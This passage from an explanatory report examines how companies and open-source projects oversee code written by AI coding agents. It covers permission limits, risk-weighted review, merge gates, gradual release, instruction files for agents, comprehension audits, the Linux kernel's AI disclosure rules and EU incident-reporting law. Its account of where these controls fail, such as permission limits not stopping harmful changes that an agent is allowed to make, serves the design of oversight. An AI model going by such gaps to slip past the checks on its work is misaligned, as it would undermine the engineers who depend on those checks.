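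The main drawback of permission limits is that, in an emergency, an agent that has found the fault must wait for someone with permission to repair it. The limits also don't prevent harmful changes that an agent is allowed to make. For example, an agent with permission to edit a single setting can still cut the storage service's wait to two seconds.

### Matching review to the harm a change could do

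Senior engineers' 50 hours would go further if they spent them on the 50 most dangerous changes, at an hour each. To choose those changes, a company can estimate the expected harm:

expected harm = chance of failure × customers affected × hours of trouble

Suppose a new report page has a 5% chance of failing, and a failure would affect 100 customers for half an hour. The expected harm is 2.5 customer-hours. Now suppose a change to the system that looks up network addresses has a 0.5% chance of failing, and a failure would affect 100,000 customers for two hours. The expected harm is 1,000 customer-hours, so this change deserves far more attention even though it is a tenth as likely to fail.

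The size of a change is a poor guide to its expected harm; changing the two-second wait, for example, means editing a single number. A better system rates each component by how much depends on it and how hard its failures are to undo. Someone has to keep those ratings up to date, and a dangerous change to a component with a low rating will get little review. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers miss too many bugs to work alone except on narrow, low-risk changes, but did not test whether sorting changes by risk prevents outages.

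Some engineers object to any rule that singles out AI, because human-written code also causes outages. Microsoft says that AI had no part in the change that brought down its email service in November 2026. A reviewer who relaxes because a person wrote the code could miss a similar defect. This is a good argument for basing the amount of review on the harm a change could do rather than on whether a person or an AI wrote it.

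Authorship can still be useful information. Someone who spent a week writing a change has usually learned how the surrounding system behaves, while someone who accepted it from an agent in ten minutes may not have. Reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues wanted AI-written pull requests (PRs) to have a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence that it worked and a person who would maintain it once merged, rather than rejecting such PRs as a class. A company could reasonably ask for the same four things on every high-risk change, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

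### Tests before merging and gradual release afterwards

Automated gates block a merge until a change has passed its tests, static analysis and often an AI review. Researchers have measured how many known bugs AI reviewers find, which makes gates the best-tested oversight measure in that respect. Gates use computing time, and developers wait longer when tests fail without good reason. Their main weakness is that they check only for conditions someone anticipated. For critical services, a person or model that did not write the change should write at least some of the tests, and some tests should deliberately slow the disks or cut off other services.

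The next protection is gradual release. A cloud company might install a new version on 1% of its servers, compare their error rate with that of the other servers, and continue only if the rates match. If the new version crashes at once, 99% of users never see it, and the company can restore the old version on the affected servers within minutes. Large cloud companies have worked this way for years, and it protects against bad changes whether a person or an AI wrote them.

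Gradual release does much less against a latent defect. Suppose that the conditions that set off a defect arise at random, on average once every 120 days, and that a release takes a week to reach every server. The chance that they arise during that week is:

1 − e^(−7/120) ≈ 6%

Even then, the company might miss a defect that appears only under heavy load. If just 1% of the servers have the defect, the other 99% can take over those servers' work.

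Google's report on its June 2025 outage describes a failure of this kind. Google had released the faulty code region by region, but the part that failed did not run until someone added a particular kind of policy two weeks later. That policy spread worldwide within seconds.

Rollback also fails when a defect has been latent for months, because returning to the earlier version would undo thousands of later changes, including security fixes. Engineers first have to find the faulty change, and at a company that makes 7,000 changes a month, a defect from four months ago could be in any of 28,000. An off switch for each risky feature lets engineers disable it without removing the code. Google ended most of its outage with such a switch. Barriers between regions also help, even before anyone knows the cause of a failure.

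Releasing a security patch slowly, for example to 1% of servers first, gives attackers time to break into the rest. Companies therefore need a faster way to release urgent patches, despite the risk of outages.

### Written instructions to agents

Many projects now keep a file of instructions for coding agents in the repository. It may list the project's coding standards, commands to run before finishing, or changes the agent must not make. In August 2026, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined whether projects with such files did better after adopting agents.

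The researchers first developed an automatic method for sorting projects into four levels, using 441 private repositories from 27 companies. Projects at the lowest level had committed no AI configuration. Those at the second level had rules, settings or coding standards, and those at the third had reusable commands or named agents with set roles. The highest level was for projects with workflows that coordinate several agents. Three people then labelled files from 35 other projects by hand, and the method agreed with them on the level of 34.

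The researchers then applied the levels to 509 open-source projects from Agarwal and colleagues' study of agents, and repeated that study's difference-in-differences analysis for each group. Their main comparison covers projects that had used no AI code editor before adopting an agent.

| Change after adopting an agent | No committed instructions | Some committed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +53% | +27% |
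| Static analysis warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose less in the projects with instructions even though the number of lines they added rose more, so slower growth does not explain the difference. But the gap could be due to chance. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, the two estimates for complexity are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. A rough test of the difference gives:

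(0.423 − 0.236) / √(0.118² + 0.077²) ≈ 1.3

A difference usually has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as statistically significant. The test is approximate because both groups share the same comparison projects, but it shows that the claim of "twice the increase" is much less certain than it sounds.

The timing is also a problem, because in the main comparison only 3.8% of the projects with instructions had committed their first instruction file before the month they adopted an agent. Most of the others wrote instructions at the same time or later, so the files cannot have shaped the agents' work from the start. Projects with instructions were also more popular, and their developers may review more strictly or use better models. The researchers describe the results as a source of hypotheses and do not claim that instructions caused the difference.

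They also recorded only whether a file existed, so an empty template counted as much as a carefully written guide. In the company repositories, developers never modified 73.8% of the files after committing them. An instruction such as "never set a wait shorter than the slowest disk response of the past year" would have prevented the two-second wait, but only if someone had thought to write it. Still, a few pages of instructions take so little time to write that critical projects should add them now, but not as a replacement for tests or limits on access. A company could test whether the files work by giving them to randomly chosen teams before those teams start using agents.

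### Audits of human understanding

A company's service can pass every test even if nobody there understands it well enough to repair it in an emergency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a way to address this risk in AI laboratories that would also suit cloud services. An independent auditor picks a recent piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence, and they may not use AI during the interview. Between them, they must know the design, how the code behaves and how they produced it.

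Under the proposal, people who cannot explain a piece of work must stop developing it and hold back any release that depends on it until they can. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release and have to roll back the affected releases. The proposal reports finding no published assurance scheme for leading AI companies that requires people to show such understanding before work may continue.

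Auditing only a sample takes less work, but it can miss rare problems. If nobody understands 20% of a team's work, an auditor who checks 20 randomly chosen pieces will almost certainly find at least one that nobody understands (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%). If nobody understands just one piece in 1,000, the same 20 checks will almost certainly miss it. Sample audits can therefore reveal a habit of approving work without understanding it, but they can't be relied on to catch a single dangerous change.

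Nobody has yet shown that the audits reduce failures. The proposal cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's work more carefully. It also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI were worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. These results make it credible that the problem exists and plausible that audits would help. The audits would take time from the engineers a company can least spare, and a team could prepare for the interview without understanding the work much better.

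### What open-source projects require

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most cloud servers, recently required contributors to disclose AI use, then dropped the requirement. Its first written policy on AI came out with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Contributors had to add an "Assisted-by" tag to any patch (a proposed change) that AI had helped to write. At first the tag named the model. In July, developers proposed shortening it to "LLM" because naming models gave their makers free advertising. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, noted in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags.

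Few contributors followed the Linux kernel's rule to tag changes made with AI. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in the version 7.3 cycle had the tag, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used AI, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. On 8 October, leading maintainers meeting in Prague agreed to drop the rule. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July as useful for many patches, now supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

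The current version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the tag, but it keeps the rules on responsibility. Only a person may sign off a patch, and that person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that looks for bugs must try to reproduce any nontrivial ones, write and test a fix, and state what it could not check. It must never send anything to the maintainers itself. These rules make the contributor do most of the checking, which saves reviewers time, but the maintainers cannot tell whether a contributor has read the code.

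Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, argued that the project still needs clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use. In October, Torvalds submitted ten patches that Claude Code had written under his direction, and reviewers found a race condition in them, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Neither he nor the agent had noticed the fault, which supports having other people review everyone's code, even that of very experienced programmers.

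The kernel has also added an AI reviewer called Sashiko, which runs several leading models on each patch to weed out false findings, according to Posch (2026) in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. Some of the models are Meta's, so the kernel's checking now depends partly on that company's budget.

Posch's claim that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions doesn't match a count of popular projects by Hora and Robbes, which Rahman and colleagues cite. Only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub had an AI policy. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Some projects do restrict AI contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them in 2024, and the operating system NetBSD began requiring special approval the same year.

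A ban is the simplest rule to state, but maintainers can't reliably detect violations, and the burden falls mostly on honest contributors. Newcomers may also suffer as maintainers protect their time. Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that projects merged 18% less of the work from one-time contributors than they would have without the pressure from AI-generated submissions. A third found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and fuller discussion in review, but this may be because projects that write policies are better run.

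### Labels, incident reports and the law

Kernel maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches. They suggested putting that information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent record of changes. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced the defects. The objection is sound, but the old tag would not have helped much either. In September, Torvalds joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test release. Constantin (2026) points out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that nobody checked the tags to see whether he was right. So many tags were missing that the answer would have been unreliable anyway.

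Labels are more likely to work when software adds them. A company that controls its engineers' tools can log which agent produced each change, and keep that log when it combines or rewrites commits. This takes little effort and doesn't rely on anyone's honesty, although it misses AI tools that employees use privately. Open-source projects don't have that control over contributors' computers. When something breaks, investigators can use the labels to check whether AI wrote the faulty code and record this in the incident report, though labels don't prevent failures by themselves.

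Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report covering matters such as severity, impact and the repair. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The Act does not require companies to state whether AI wrote the faulty code, and the reports go to the authorities, not the public.

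Cloud services mostly come under the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires a final report on significant incidents to include the likely root cause. A company could truthfully report "race condition" without looking into who or what wrote the code. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, because its strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, and an ordinary storage service doesn't become one just because an agent wrote its code.

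Regulators could add a question about AI's role in the faulty code change to the final reports that companies file under the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2. Companies that keep automatic logs could answer it in minutes. Regulators could then publish yearly totals showing how often companies can trace their failures to AI, without exposing any one company's code.
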